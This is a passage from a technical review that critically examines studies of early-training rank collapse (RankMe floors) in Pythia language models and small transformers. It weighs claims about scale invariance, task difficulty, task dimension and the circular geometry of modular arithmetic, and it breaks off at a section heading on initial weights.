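| In-context learning | New labels to pick up from four examples | 16 |
| Arithmetic | Sums and products after three worked examples | 200 |

The models had 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Billa used all 154 public checkpoints for the two smaller models and 72 for the largest. An earlier version of the study covered the largest model only from step 50,000 to step 80,000, too late to see a floor. RankMe fell by 50 to 90% on every prompt set and at every size, reached its minimum between steps 32 and 256, then partly recovered. The late compression also appeared in the 2.8B model, where RankMe on the Pile passages declined from 520 to 484 between steps 100,000 and 143,000.

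For six of the seven prompt sets, the floor at 2.8B was within 4 to 22% of the floor at 160M. For in-context learning, the difference was 41%. Billa attributes this to the set's low floor, since a small absolute change is a large percentage of a small number. That may be part of the reason, but the arithmetic prompts had an even lower RankMe in the smaller models, and their floor still differed by no more than 22%. The in-context set also has only 16 prompts, the fewest of all, so a few unusual ones could shift its floor considerably.

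Billa screened seven more benchmarks for a task that is difficult for Pythia and chose logical deduction, in which the model must work out the order of several objects from clues. On this eighth set, the floor was 6.8 at 410M parameters and 7.8 at 2.8B, which Billa describes as scale-invariant.

### Are these differences small enough to call the floor constant?

A change of 4 to 22% is small compared with a 17.5-fold increase in parameters. If the floor grew in proportion to width, it would have more than tripled between the smallest and largest models, so these results rule out proportional growth for the prompts tested. A slow trend is much harder to exclude, and it would matter for predictions about far larger models.

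If a floor followed a power law in parameter count, a 22% fall over a 17.5-fold increase would imply a further fall of about 40% between 2.8 billion and one trillion parameters. The logical deduction floor would instead rise from 7.8 to about 12. The data don't support a power law or any other curve, because a trend can always be fitted perfectly to two sizes, and three barely test it. But the example shows how differences that seem negligible within Pythia could become large in a model hundreds of times bigger.

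Billa reports that the floors on the seven standard sets were slightly but systematically lower at 2.8B than at 160M. If the true floors were constant and the differences were only noise, some should be higher and some lower. The consistent direction could reflect a real effect of size, but it is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all seven come from the same pair of networks and one unusual training run could shift them all. On logical deduction, the floor was about 15% higher in the larger model. The evidence therefore fits a floor that falls slightly with size on some inputs and rises on others at least as well as it fits a single constant.

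Billa trained each small transformer with three random seeds, but both studies used only one training run per size for the language models, so it is unknown how much their floors vary between runs. Li and colleagues' error bars come from different subsets of the data, not different networks. Pythia's developers have since released runs with new seeds at sizes up to 410M, which would let researchers measure the variation between runs for two of the three sizes Billa used.

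The spacing of the checkpoints adds to the uncertainty about the floors. Each early Pythia checkpoint comes at twice the step number of the one before, so only four (steps 32, 64, 128 and 256) cover the whole window in which the minimum falls. Both logical deduction floors are from step 32, and the next checkpoint is step 64. A minimum between those steps would be missed, which could create a false difference between the models' floors or hide a real one.

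The networks also differ in more than size. Pythia 2.8B is deeper as well as wider than Pythia 160M, and its peak learning rate is 0.00016, compared with 0.0006 for the smaller model. Both learning rates rise linearly over the first 1,430 steps, so at any step during the collapse the small model's learning rate is nearly four times the large model's. If a higher learning rate deepens the collapse, this difference could partly cancel or exaggerate a true effect of size.

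### The ordering breaks down during the collapse

Billa also cites the order of the prompt sets as evidence that the geometry transfers across model sizes. The seven sets had the same order by RankMe at 160M and 410M. Between 160M and 2.8B, arithmetic and in-context learning swapped places, which lowered Spearman's rank correlation to 0.964 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). The correlation stayed above 0.92 at 71 of the 72 checkpoints the two models shared.

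The exception was step 32, when the correlation fell to 0.536. Two random rankings of seven items agree at least that well about one time in eight. Billa places this step at the peak of the collapse, so the ordering was least stable in the period that determines the floors. The two models may have been at different points of a very rapid fall, in which case the floors could still be in much the same order. The other 71 checkpoints can't show whether they are, because nearly all of them come from long after the collapse.

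The high correlation probably reflects the prompts more than learning. It was already high at step 0, so the two models ranked the prompt sets in nearly the same order before any training. An untrained network produces more varied vectors for varied text than for repetitive text. Pile passages differ in almost every word, while the arithmetic prompts reuse digits and a fixed layout, so any two networks of the same design would probably rank these two sets the same way.

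### Prompts are not training tasks

In Billa's small transformers, the inputs used to measure a floor come from the same distribution as the training data. Addition problems, for example, are used as probes and also make up about an eighth of the training examples. Only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so training acts directly on the hidden states that produce the answers.

Pythia learns to predict every token in a broad mixture of text. Word analogies, or sums in the particular layout that Billa used, make up a tiny part of that text at most. The network also reaches its floor very early, at step 32, when it has processed about 67 million of its roughly 300 billion training tokens, or 0.02%. A floor on factual prompts at that stage can't be the number of dimensions needed to recall facts, because the network hasn't yet learned any. It more likely reflects how a network that has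 learned little beyond token frequencies responds to short, similar sentences.

The small transformers haven't learned modular arithmetic when they reach their floor either, so an early floor is not unique to language models. But by then they have already been training on modular arithmetic problems. For Pythia, only the Pile passages come close to this, because they are taken from its training corpus. These passages cover many topics and kinds of text, though, so their floor reflects the mixture and can't be attributed to any one task.

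The rows of the activation matrix also differ in what they represent. Each Pile passage presumably supplied many rows, one per token. If Billa processed the other sets in the same way, their floors reflect both differences between prompts and differences between positions within a prompt. In a set with a fixed layout, differences between positions could make up much of the total. A stable floor might then mean that models of different sizes process the layout similarly, even if they process the content differently.

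### Can a small model predict a large one?

Billa considers it confirmed that a small model can be used to forecast the geometry of a model with 17.5 times as many parameters, but regards it as an open question whether this works when the larger model has a hundred times as many.

The claim has some support if only a rough estimate of the floor is needed. The collapse removed between 50 and 90% of the initial RankMe, so the share that remained varied by up to a factor of five across prompt sets and models. Compared with that range, an error of 4 to 22% is fairly small. Measurements of the 160M model alone would have been enough to predict that the 2.8B model would collapse within its first few hundred steps, and roughly how far it would collapse on six of the seven sets.

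But Billa compared the models after measuring both, and did not use the small one to predict the large one's floors in advance. A real test would fix the predictions first and then check whether they beat a simpler method, such as measuring the large model's RankMe before training and assuming that it will shrink by a typical percentage. Rank correlations are a poor substitute because they would be just as high if every value in the large model were double the value in the small one, and they were already high at step 0, before the models had learned anything.

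Logical deduction also shows that a small model can predict a larger model's floor well and still be a bad guide to what the larger model will learn. Using the 410M model's floor of 6.8 to predict the 2.8B model's floor of 7.8 would have given an error of 13%. Yet the 2.8B model's accuracy rose from 0% at step 10,000 to 50% at the end of training, while the 410M model's accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

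The models in these comparisons also come from a single family, with the same design and training corpus. This makes the effect of size easier to isolate, but it leaves open whether results from a small model in one family would predict those from a large model in another. Testing across a hundredfold difference in size needs no new training, because Pythia already includes public checkpoints at 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

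## Do harder tasks have higher floors?

Task difficulty and task dimension are different properties, though they are easy to confuse because multiplying is harder than copying and also seems to need more dimensions. Task difficulty is the number of training steps a given model needs to learn the task. Task dimension is the smallest number of representation dimensions with which a network can solve the task, under a stated kind of readout (the rule that turns a hidden state into an answer). Logical deduction was much harder for the 410M Pythia model than for the 2.8B model, yet the two models' floors were only about 15% apart.

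A task's difficulty and the number of dimensions it needs can change independently. Computing the parity of a longer string takes more work, but there are still only two possible answers, which a linear readout can separate along a single direction. Copying a list of 64 random numbers is simple, but it takes 64 dimensions with a linear readout.

### Equal difficulty, different floors

Billa classes copying, reversing, comparing, parity and sorting as easy, and addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication as hard. Each task has three levels, with longer inputs or larger numbers at the higher levels. The table uses data from the revised version of the study, which has six model sizes, and shows the training step at which each model acquired each of five tasks at the middle level.

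| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Sorting | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Addition | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Modular arithmetic | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiplication | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

By this measure, modular arithmetic and multiplication are almost equally hard, since their learning times differ by less than 15% at every model size. So difficulty can't explain why modular arithmetic has the lowest floor that Billa reports while the floor for multiplication rises as the models grow.

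Sorting doesn't fit the expectation either. It has the highest floor in the first version of the study, but in the revision the models learn it in a seventh to a quarter of the time they need for modular arithmetic. In the first version, though, sorting took longer to learn than modular arithmetic at the middle level. If that result is right, the two tasks are both slow to learn but have the highest and lowest floors, which also doesn't support the idea that difficulty sets the floor.

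Multiplication gets easier as models get larger, with the largest model learning it in about half as many steps as the smallest, but the floor rises. This is the opposite of what we would expect if harder tasks had higher floors. It doesn't show that easier tasks have higher floors, because model size also changes.

A cleaner comparison would keep the network and the kind of task the same and vary only the level. On the smallest model, modular arithmetic takes 3,200 steps at the first level and 16,000 at the third. If its floor were the same at both levels, that would be good evidence against an effect of difficulty, but neither version's text gives floors by level. Even this comparison would be flawed, because the range of possible answers also changes, with remainders going up to 6 at the first level and up to 22 at the third.

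### A threshold that guessing can reach

Parity would avoid that flaw, since the answer is odd or even whether the string has four bits or eight. But Billa's learning times for parity may not measure learning. A model counts as having learned parity once it gets half the answers right at three checkpoints in a row, and a model that always answers "odd" can do that by chance.

If each checkpoint is tested on 1,000 fresh problems, a model that always gives the same answer would reach 50% accuracy at about half the checkpoints, and would do so three times in a row after about 1,300 steps on average. Billa's 18 learning times for parity (three levels at six model sizes) range from 300 to 3,700 steps and average 1,450, and neither string length nor model size has a consistent effect on them. At the middle level, all five models for which Billa reports accuracy at the last checkpoint before acquisition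 scored between 42 and 49%. Much of this apparent learning looks like guessing, so parity may be far harder than its label suggests.

Comparing two numbers has the same problem. If the numbers are drawn independently at random, always answering "greater" is right 49.4% of the time for two-digit numbers but only 45% for one-digit numbers, which are more often equal. That would explain why five of the six models acquired the two-digit version before the one-digit version, which is otherwise surprising. The difficulty of two of the five easy tasks is therefore uncertain, which affects any test of whether floors predict the order of learning.

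### Floors are poor predictors of learning order

Billa tested this by comparing the RankMe of each task at its floor with the step at which the model acquired it. In the first version, the rank correlation across tasks ranged in strength from 0.57 to 0.90. However, two separate clusters of tasks can produce a strong correlation even if floors are unrelated to learning time within each cluster.

Billa therefore also calculated concordance, the share of task pairs for which the floors correctly predict which task the model learns first. Guessing would give 50%.

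| Pairs of tasks | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% | 93% |
| Both hard | 78% | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Both easy | 27% | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Learning order reverses between model sizes | 26% | – |

Floors separate easy tasks from hard ones but are of little use for ranking tasks within either group. The 78% for hard tasks was the most promising result in the first version, but it didn't hold up in the revision. The revision has only three hard tasks, and so three pairs at each size, which would make a real relation difficult to detect. The last row is a harder test because no fixed ranking of the tasks can be right at every size. When two tasks swapped places, the floors did worse than chance.

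Even the separation between easy and hard tasks may not mean that the floor contains information about later learning. The models learn to copy strings between steps 300 and 800, while the collapse is still under way. Copying requires a network to give different digits different hidden states, which could raise the floor. So the floor of an easy task may already reflect what the network has learned, while the floor of a hard task comes long before the network can solve it.

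Billa also found that the RankMe minimum came before acquisition in all 54 combinations of hard task, model size and random seed. But this is nearly true by definition, because the minimum comes early for every task and Billa labels a task hard if models typically take thousands of steps to learn it. In a separate count, the minimum came first in 89% of cases for the 25.2M and 85M models, presumably because that count included single-digit multiplication, which they learned by steps 900 and 500 respectively.

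A collapse in RankMe followed by a recovery is not a reliable sign that a model will learn a task. On logical deduction, RankMe collapsed and recovered within the first 1,000 steps in both Pythia models, but only the larger one went on to reach 50% accuracy. This is a counterexample to Billa's conclusion that RankMe shows whether a model will gain a capability, though not when it will do so relative to other capabilities.

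### Tasks with a known dimension

Even if difficulty doesn't set the floor, the task's dimension might. To test this, Gowda and Mittal used matrices to build tasks whose dimension they knew in advance. The network receives a list x of 64 random numbers and has to output Wx, where W is a fixed 64 × 64 "teacher" matrix. If W has rank r, the correct outputs vary in only r directions, so a network with a linear output layer needs at least r dimensions in its last hidden layer. Gowda and Mittal used ranks of 1, 4, 16, 24, 32 and 64.

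They sorted all 4,084 runs into three kinds of trajectory and treated the extreme form of the low-rank kind as a category of its own:

| Trajectory | Stable rank during training | Share of runs | Runs with final loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent high rank | Always above 1.5 | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| Collapse and recovery | Falls to 1.5 or less, ends above it | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| Persistent low rank | Falls to 1.5 or less, barely recovers | 25.6% | 41.0% |
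| Persistent rank-one collapse | Reaches 1.05 or less and ends there | 27.1% | 0.9% |

For the last category, RankMe must also end at 1.5 or less. This excludes networks in which one direction dominates but many weaker ones still carry information. One image classifier ended with a stable rank of 1.05 in its narrowest layer, but its RankMe there was 10.4 and it classified 90% of test images correctly.

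Networks that collapsed and recovered were by far the most successful. This doesn't show that recovery causes success, because the categories depend on where a run ends. Gowda and Mittal also tried to forecast success from the first quarter of training. Of the networks that had collapsed and begun to recover by then, 35.8% eventually succeeded, compared with 4.9% of those still near their minimum.

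The test of task dimension used 2,268 of the runs, 378 at each teacher rank. For each network, Gowda and Mittal took the lowest rank in any layer at any logged epoch and checked whether it rose with the rank of the teacher. It did not, with a Spearman correlation of 0.008 for stable rank (p = 0.72) and 0.004 for RankMe (p = 0.85). They conclude that depth and the activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer) govern the collapse, not the rank of the task.

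### Most of these minima were probably set before training

The networks in this test were poorly suited to showing whether task dimension sets the floor, so the result is weaker evidence against that idea than it first appears. At every teacher rank, the median of the lowest stable rank was 1.00, the smallest possible value. A lower-dimensional task therefore couldn't have reduced the stable rank any further in at least half of the networks.

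About 42% of the runs in this grid were persistent rank-one collapses. When Gowda and Mittal repeated the grid with two more random seeds, all 2,846 such runs already had a stable rank of 1.05 or less at the first logged epoch. Each training step uses all the data, so that epoch comes after a single step. The target could hardly have shaped these representations so soon. Gowda and Mittal describe the runs as trapped in an early rank-one state and don't claim that training caused the collapse.

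The starting weights are one reason. Half of the networks started with rank-one weight matrices, which squeeze the variation in their inputs onto a line before the activation function. Persistent rank-one collapse occurred in 54% of these runs and 29% of runs with ordinary starting weights.

The averages also suggest that the minima were mostly fixed early. The lowest RankMe had a standard deviation of about 11.5 across the 378 networks at each teacher rank, so six averages from unrelated groups would typically span about 1.5 dimensions. The actual averages all lay between 8.89 and 9.01. Each network design appears at every teacher rank, so a given design probably had nearly the same minimum whatever the target, as we would expect if the design and starting weights had largely determined the minimum before training began.

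The small dataset narrows the range of tasks further. The correct outputs for the 32 training examples can span at most 32 dimensions, so a teacher of rank 64 gives training targets with the same number of dimensions as a teacher of rank 32.

Gowda and Mittal's measure of the minimum could also hide an effect. They took the lowest rank in any layer, which, unlike a last-layer floor, may come from a layer far from where the network has to separate its answers, and from a different layer in each run. They logged epochs 1, 10, 50 and 100, then continued at wide intervals, so they could also have missed a brief collapse between measurements.

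The rank-one networks probably didn't fail for lack of dimensions. A single direction is enough to learn a rank-one teacher if it is the right one. If the rank-one collapses in the grid were spread evenly over the six teacher ranks, about 160 of them had a rank-one teacher. But only about 10 of the 1,106 rank-one collapses among all 4,084 runs reached a loss below 0.001, so most of the networks that needed only one dimension must have failed too. Persistent rank-one collapse therefore looks like a breakdown in training, unlike Billa's floors, from which the networks recovered and went on to learn.

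Higher-rank tasks were somewhat harder in these runs, but their minima were no higher. In a statistical model that controls for the network's design and trajectory, each additional unit of teacher rank lowers the odds of success by about 1.6%, so the estimated odds at rank 32 are about 60% of those at rank 1. Part of this difference may come from the success criterion. Low-rank targets vary less overall, so a network can reach a fixed loss while capturing a smaller share of that variation.

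The test also provides no evidence about the effect of width. The base hidden width was 256, and the grid doesn't list width among the settings that varied. Gowda and Mittal varied width only in their image-classification experiments. The networks had from 1 to 64 layers, so their parameter counts differed greatly, but only because of depth.

The null result is good evidence that a network can fall into a rank-one state for reasons unrelated to its task, but weak evidence that task dimension has no effect in networks that start with varied representations and learn successfully. An analysis limited to such networks would be more informative, especially if it used the last layer and closely spaced checkpoints.

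### Markov chains show an endpoint, not a floor

A different experiment did find a large effect of the training data on dimensionality. Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, trained small networks on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chains had 16 possible tokens. They differed in correlation length, which measures how far along the sequence a token still provides information about later ones:

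ξ = −1 / ln|λ₂|

Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. Correlations shrink by a factor of |λ₂| at each step. In the short-correlation chain, λ₂ was about 0.44 and ξ about 1.2, so nearly all information about a token was gone after five steps. In the long-correlation chain, λ₂ was about 0.86 and ξ about 6.7.

Each network had six blocks and a width of 64. Haggi-Mani and Rish replaced 15% of the tokens with zeros and trained each network to predict the missing ones. They then measured effective rank, using the same formula as RankMe, on 4,096 token positions with no tokens replaced.

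With the short-correlation chain, effective rank at the end of training fell from 14.4 at the input to 3.4 after the third block and 1.7 after the last. With the long-correlation chain, it stayed between about 8 and 11 in every layer. Haggi-Mani and Rish interpret this as selective compression, in which the network keeps the directions relevant to prediction and discards the rest. The comparison depends on measuring each position separately. When they averaged the vectors in each sequence first, the long-correlation network also appeared to collapse to about one dimension. They traced this to the long-correlation data, in which the chain changes slowly and lingers in a few states, so the averages form a few clusters.

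The value of 1.7 is close to Billa's floor for modular arithmetic, but it comes from step 10,000, the last step of training, rather than a low point followed by recovery. After the third block, effective rank was still near 8 at step 8,000 and reached 3.4 only by the end. Longer training might have lowered it further, or led to a similar late drop with the long-correlation chain. The checkpoints were also about 1,000 steps apart, so they could have missed a collapse as early and brief as Billa's in both networks.

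The explanation based on relevance has a deeper problem. These networks have no attention, so they process each position on its own and can't use the surrounding tokens, however informative those are. The input at a hidden position is always a vector of zeros, so the best possible prediction there is always the overall token frequencies. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge this, but still interpret the difference in rank as a real effect of the data's structure.

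Both chains thus require a constant answer and have the same task dimension. The loss covers only the hidden positions, while the effective ranks are measured on visible tokens. Training doesn't directly reward the network for keeping the visible tokens apart or for merging them, so their final dimensionality is a side effect of learning the constant answer.

Token frequencies could plausibly explain at least part of the difference. Without attention or position information, every occurrence of a token has the same hidden vector, so the 4,096 rows contain at most 16 distinct vectors. The long-correlation chain uses some tokens much more often than others, which lowers its effective rank at the input to 11.2, compared with 14.4 for the other chain. Because of these frequencies, the two networks also had to learn different constant predictions, with nearly equal probabilities for the short-correlation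 chain and very unequal ones for the long-correlation chain. The experiment shows that the data can greatly change final dimensionality in a network of fixed size, but it doesn't isolate correlation length as the cause.

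## Is the floor of two in modular arithmetic the dimension of the task?

Billa thinks the floor of two is the dimension of the task. The conjecture is that a network collapses to the fewest dimensions in which it can still distinguish the answers, and that modular arithmetic needs only two because remainders fit on a circle. In the first version of the study, the floors averaged 2.12 for modular arithmetic, 3.93 for addition and 5.25 for multiplication across five model sizes. If the task sets the floor for modular arithmetic, widening the network should not change it.

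### Remainders on a circle

Take arithmetic modulo a prime number p, so that the possible answers are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Put each answer x at the point

(cos 2πkx/p, sin 2πkx/p)

The whole number k is the frequency. With k = 1, the answers are in order around the circle, like the hours on a clock. With k = 5, each answer is five places after the previous one. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a sum that passes p wraps around to the start, which is what taking a remainder does.

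A linear readout scores every candidate answer c by multiplying the hidden state with a vector that belongs to c. If that vector is c's own point on the circle, the score is

score(c) = cos(2πk(x − c)/p)

The right answer scores 1, and the two neighbouring points on the circle have the next-highest score, cos(2π/p). The gap, 1 − cos(2π/p), is positive for every p, so two dimensions are enough.

One dimension isn't enough if the readout has no bias. On a line through the origin, every score is proportional to the position on the line, so one candidate wins everywhere on the positive side and another everywhere on the negative side. With a bias, one dimension is enough. If the answers are placed along a line and the hidden state is at position x, the candidate at position c can be scored by 2xc − c², which is highest at c = x. A component that all hidden states share can act as a bias, so a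 line that misses the origin is another way to solve the task with two dimensions.

A practical drawback of the circle is that the gap shrinks roughly as 2π²/p². It is about 0.037 for p = 23, the largest modulus in Billa's experiments, and about 0.0015 for p = 113. For softmax to give the right answer a 90% probability, the network has to multiply its scores by about 78 for p = 23 and about 1,900 for p = 113. This takes large weights, but Billa trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero.

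### More circles widen the gap

A second circle with a different frequency helps because neighbours on one circle need not be neighbours on the other. With p = 23 and frequencies 1 and 5, the answers 7 and 8 are one place apart on the first circle but five places apart on the second, so a network that adds the two scores can separate them easily. The total length of the hidden state is 1 throughout the table, so the improvement does not come from longer vectors.

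| Frequencies used, p = 23 | Dimensions | Gap to nearest rival | Factor needed for 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.037 | 78 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 0.42 | 9 |
| All 11 | 22 | 1.05 | 5 |

With all 11 frequencies, every pair of answers is equally far apart. The theory of neural collapse predicts the same arrangement for the last layer of a classifier with K classes. The class averages, once centred, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and they take up K − 1 dimensions. This assumes equally common classes, a layer with at least K − 1 dimensions, and training that continues long after the network has fitted all its examples. For 23 answers, 2 is the smallest number of dimensions that works, and 22 are needed to keep all the answers as far apart as possible.

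Trained networks can end up between the two. Billa cites Nanda and colleagues (2023), *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, for the finding that two Fourier components, the cosine and sine of one frequency, suffice. But the transformer they analyzed, which had learned addition modulo 113, used five frequencies, each forming a circle, for a total of ten dimensions.

### Needing a wide network is different from filling it

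One recent experiment seems to suggest that modular addition needs far more than two dimensions. In *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, Acharya and Dhakal (2026) trained small networks without attention to add modulo P. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it gets unseen ones right. They varied the modulus and the embedding width (the length of the vector that represents each input number). Networks whose embedding width was below roughly P failed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen sums within a million steps.

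Acharya and Dhakal explain this by saying that the solution needs P Fourier modes, which a narrower embedding cannot hold, but they did not count the modes in their trained networks. A function of a remainder modulo P has P modes: a constant, plus a cosine and a sine for each of the (P − 1)/2 frequencies. However, a network can pick out every answer with just one cosine and sine pair. Acharya and Dhakal's plot for P = 97 shows the embeddings in a clear circle along their two strongest directions, but it omits all the other directions, so it can't show whether the network used more circles.

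Extra width may help the network learn even if the finished solution doesn't use it. Training starts with a random vector for each number. If there are more numbers than dimensions, those vectors can't all be independent, and no change to the next layer's weights can alter its response to one number without also altering its response to others. A wider embedding removes that interference. By the end of training, the vectors could still lie close to a single circle, with most of the width unused. Embedding width limits how many dimensions a network can use, whereas RankMe estimates how many it does use, and Acharya and Dhakal report only the effect of the limit.

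Width also can't explain all of the failures. Networks with moduli below 23 failed at every setting of the optimiser's stability constant, even though a smaller modulus leaves more room in an embedding of a given width. Acharya and Dhakal call this a capacity problem too, but a shortage of examples seems at least as likely, because there are only 289 possible input pairs modulo 17, compared with 9,409 modulo 97.

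These results do not contradict a floor of two. Billa's narrowest model has a width of 128 and the largest modulus P is 23, so all six models would meet the condition that width be at least P. The comparison is loose, though, because Billa's networks take numbers as strings of digits and have no separate embedding for each number.

### Two dimensions would be enough for multiplication too

The readout from the circle never uses the arithmetic, which is a more serious problem for Billa's argument. The readout works for any set of answers, as long as each has its own point. Billa's networks output their answers one character at a time from a vocabulary of 41, so a hidden state only has to select one character. All 41 characters would fit on a circle with a gap of about 0.012, and the ten digits alone would have a gap of 0.19.

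By this standard, every task with three or more possible output characters has a task dimension of two, including addition and multiplication. If networks collapsed to the minimum dimension a linear readout needs, multiplication would have the same floor as modular arithmetic. Billa suggests that larger models preserve more structure than multiplication requires. If so, something other than that minimum sets the floor for multiplication, and it could also set the floor for modular arithmetic.

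Billa could reply that a network needs more dimensions to compute a product than to output it, because it has to store partial results and carried digits. This is reasonable for the middle layers, but the main reported floors come from the last layer, where the network only has to output the next character.

A nonlinear readout makes the problem worse. Jacot's *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) defines the bottleneck rank of a function as the smallest number k for which the function splits into two steps, each continuous and piecewise linear, with only k numbers passing between them. The paper shows that very deep fully connected networks with activation functions such as ReLU, trained with weight decay, tend to learn functions of low rank in roughly this sense. A linear teacher of rank 4 has a bottleneck rank of 4. But a function of rank 1 can always fit a finite list of problems,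 because the first step can put every problem at its own point on a line and the second can zigzag to the right output at each point. This applies to both modular arithmetic and multiplication, so bottleneck rank doesn't give a task dimension of two either.

The circle also fits Billa's version of modular arithmetic less well than the textbook version. Each problem gives a number and a modulus and asks for the remainder, and each difficulty level mixes three or four moduli. The remainder 3 is at 154 degrees on the circle for modulus 7 but at 83 degrees on the circle for modulus 13. The readout has only one vector for the character "3", so the network must either convert one angle into the other before the last layer or use more dimensions.

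Remainders above nine cause further trouble because they take two characters. If answers have no leading zeros, the first character is "1" for the remainder 1 and for 10 to 19. A linear readout from a circle can give each character only one unbroken arc, but with p = 23 and k = 1, the remainders 2 to 9 separate 1 from 10 on one side, and 20, 21, 22 and 0 separate 19 from 1 on the other. No other frequency puts all the "1" answers next to one another, so the circle that makes modular addition easy can't directly produce the first character of the answer. The network could move its answers to a different circle, arranged by character, but that circle would work equally well for multiplication.

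### The floor comes long before the learning

The floor appears too early to be the circle on which a trained network may keep its remainders. RankMe drops sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, but the models take 3,500 to 16,000 steps to learn modular arithmetic at the two harder levels.

The network might build the circle early and only later learn to use it. Billa's probes partly test this. At each checkpoint, Billa trained a separate linear classifier to predict the next answer character from the last layer's hidden states. If the classifier succeeds where the network fails, the hidden states already contain information that the network can't yet put into its output.

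The probe made very little such progress on modular arithmetic. In the first version, it was right 63 to 66% of the time on untrained networks and had improved by 0 to 6 percentage points by the last checkpoint before acquisition, compared with 9 to 18 points for addition and 4 to 21 for multiplication. Billa tested the probe on 40 examples per task, so a difference of a few points means little. But a finished circle from which a linear readout could select the answers should have raised the probe's accuracy much more than this, and the probe had gained almost nothing thousands of steps after the floor.

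Billa interprets the collapse as an early commitment, in which the output layers shrink to the dimension of the task and the rest of the network then adjusts to support them. If so, freezing the last layers during the collapse should delay learning. Billa tested this by freezing layers for the first 1,000 steps. The smallest model, which has two layers, learned addition 14,000 steps later when the last layer was frozen and 8,000 steps earlier when the first was frozen. This fits Billa's interpretation, although freezing one of two layers stops half the network from training.

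The result didn't carry over to a model with six layers. Freezing its last two layers delayed multiplication by 6,000 steps, but the model learned addition and modular arithmetic sooner than it did without the freeze. Blocking changes in the layers that collapse most therefore did no harm to modular arithmetic, the task with the clearest floor. Billa regards the experiment as inconclusive at this size, and the freeze may have been too short.

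In a loosely similar case, Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The task requires counting characters, and the counts came to lie in order along a one-dimensional curve. The curve emerged abruptly, just as the network began to predict accurately. If remainders behave the same way, their circle should appear when the network learns modular arithmetic, well after the dimensionality reaches its floor.

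The theoretical results have the same limitation. Neural collapse concerns the last stage of training, and Jacot's theory concerns the functions that weight decay eventually favours, so neither describes the states a network passes through in its first thousand steps. A network that starts from random weights can pass through a two-dimensional state whether its final solution has two dimensions or 22.

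Measurements of trained networks would therefore be better evidence for the circle than the floor is. Billa writes that the last layer stays compressed after a task is learned, and gives modular arithmetic, with two effective dimensions, as an example. But "compressed" may only mean lower-dimensional than the middle layers, because in the study RankMe generally recovers before the network learns a hard task.

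### A shared direction could also give a value near two

The main alternative is that nearly all the hidden states point the same way at the floor, perhaps because the network has learned little more than how often each answer occurs. That shared direction alone would give a RankMe of about 1, and small differences between examples would raise it to around 2. The three sets of hidden states below all have a RankMe of 2. In the last two, the strongest direction is the average hidden state, so centring removes it.

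| Hidden states | Relative singular values | Stable rank | RankMe after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle around the origin | 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| A circle far from the origin | 6.8, 1, 1 | 1.04 | 2 |
| A shared vector and ten faint directions | 66, then ten of 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

A RankMe of 2 is thus compatible with anywhere from two to ten dimensions of real variation. Billa's formula has no centring step, and the study doesn't specify which token positions went into RankMe, though the probes used the answer positions. If every row came from the equals sign, all examples would share that token's embedding even before training. But according to the first version, RankMe began at four to nine times its floor value, so the shared token can't fully explain the low RankMe. Something during training must have strengthened the shared component or weakened the differences.

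The floor of 1.7 measured in the model with 1.8 million parameters fits a shared direction better than a circle. A RankMe of 1.7 means the largest singular value is at least 3.5 times the second, however many directions there are. Remainders spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin would give two equal singular values. The remainders in the mixed problems aren't spread perfectly evenly, because small ones occur with every modulus, but only a very uneven spread would produce a ratio of 3.5.

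The same value casts doubt on Billa's claim that the circle sets a hard floor of about two effective dimensions. If the circle is flattened into a narrow ellipse, the readout can still identify every answer by giving more weight to the short direction. The RankMe of the ellipse can be anywhere between 1 and 2, so even a network that solves the task with a circle need not keep RankMe at two.

The shared-direction account doesn't easily explain the differences between tasks. If uneven answers strengthen the shared direction, the task with the most uneven answers should have the lowest floor. If problems are drawn evenly from their ranges and answers have no leading zeros, the sum of two two-digit numbers starts with "1" in 60% of cases, while a remainder at the middle level starts with "1" in only about 21%. Yet the average floor for addition is nearly twice as high. The later digits of a sum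 are much more even, which could raise RankMe if it includes their positions. Without knowing which positions it includes, it's hard to say whether answer frequencies really fail to explain the ordering.

The early timing and the weak probe results make a shared direction with some variation around it more likely than a finished circle of remainders. Two dimensions can be enough for the circle, but that is no reason to expect a network that can't yet do modular arithmetic to be using those two already.

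Testing larger models alone won't settle whether the floor of two is the dimension of the task. Billa predicts that if the floor is still 2.0 in models with billions of parameters, it reflects the task's intrinsic dimension. But a shared direction remains a single direction at any width, so it could produce the same constant value. A floor that stayed at two would therefore fit both explanations, although one that rose with model size would count against the circle. The two explanations differ in whether a hidden state's position along the two strongest directions changes with the remainder, which RankMe can't measure because it depends only on the singular values.

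## Can architecture and training settings move the floor?

If the task alone fixed the floor, changing a network's starting weights or optimiser would not change the floor. Gopalani and Hu's attention experiments are already evidence against this, but they involved forcing a network to attend to the right tokens, which is not part of ordinary training. Researchers more usually vary the size of the initial weights, the depth and width of the network, and the optimiser. Several of these clearly affect dimensionality, but nearly all the measurements were taken before training or long after the floor.

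### Smaller initial weights leave fewer dimensions

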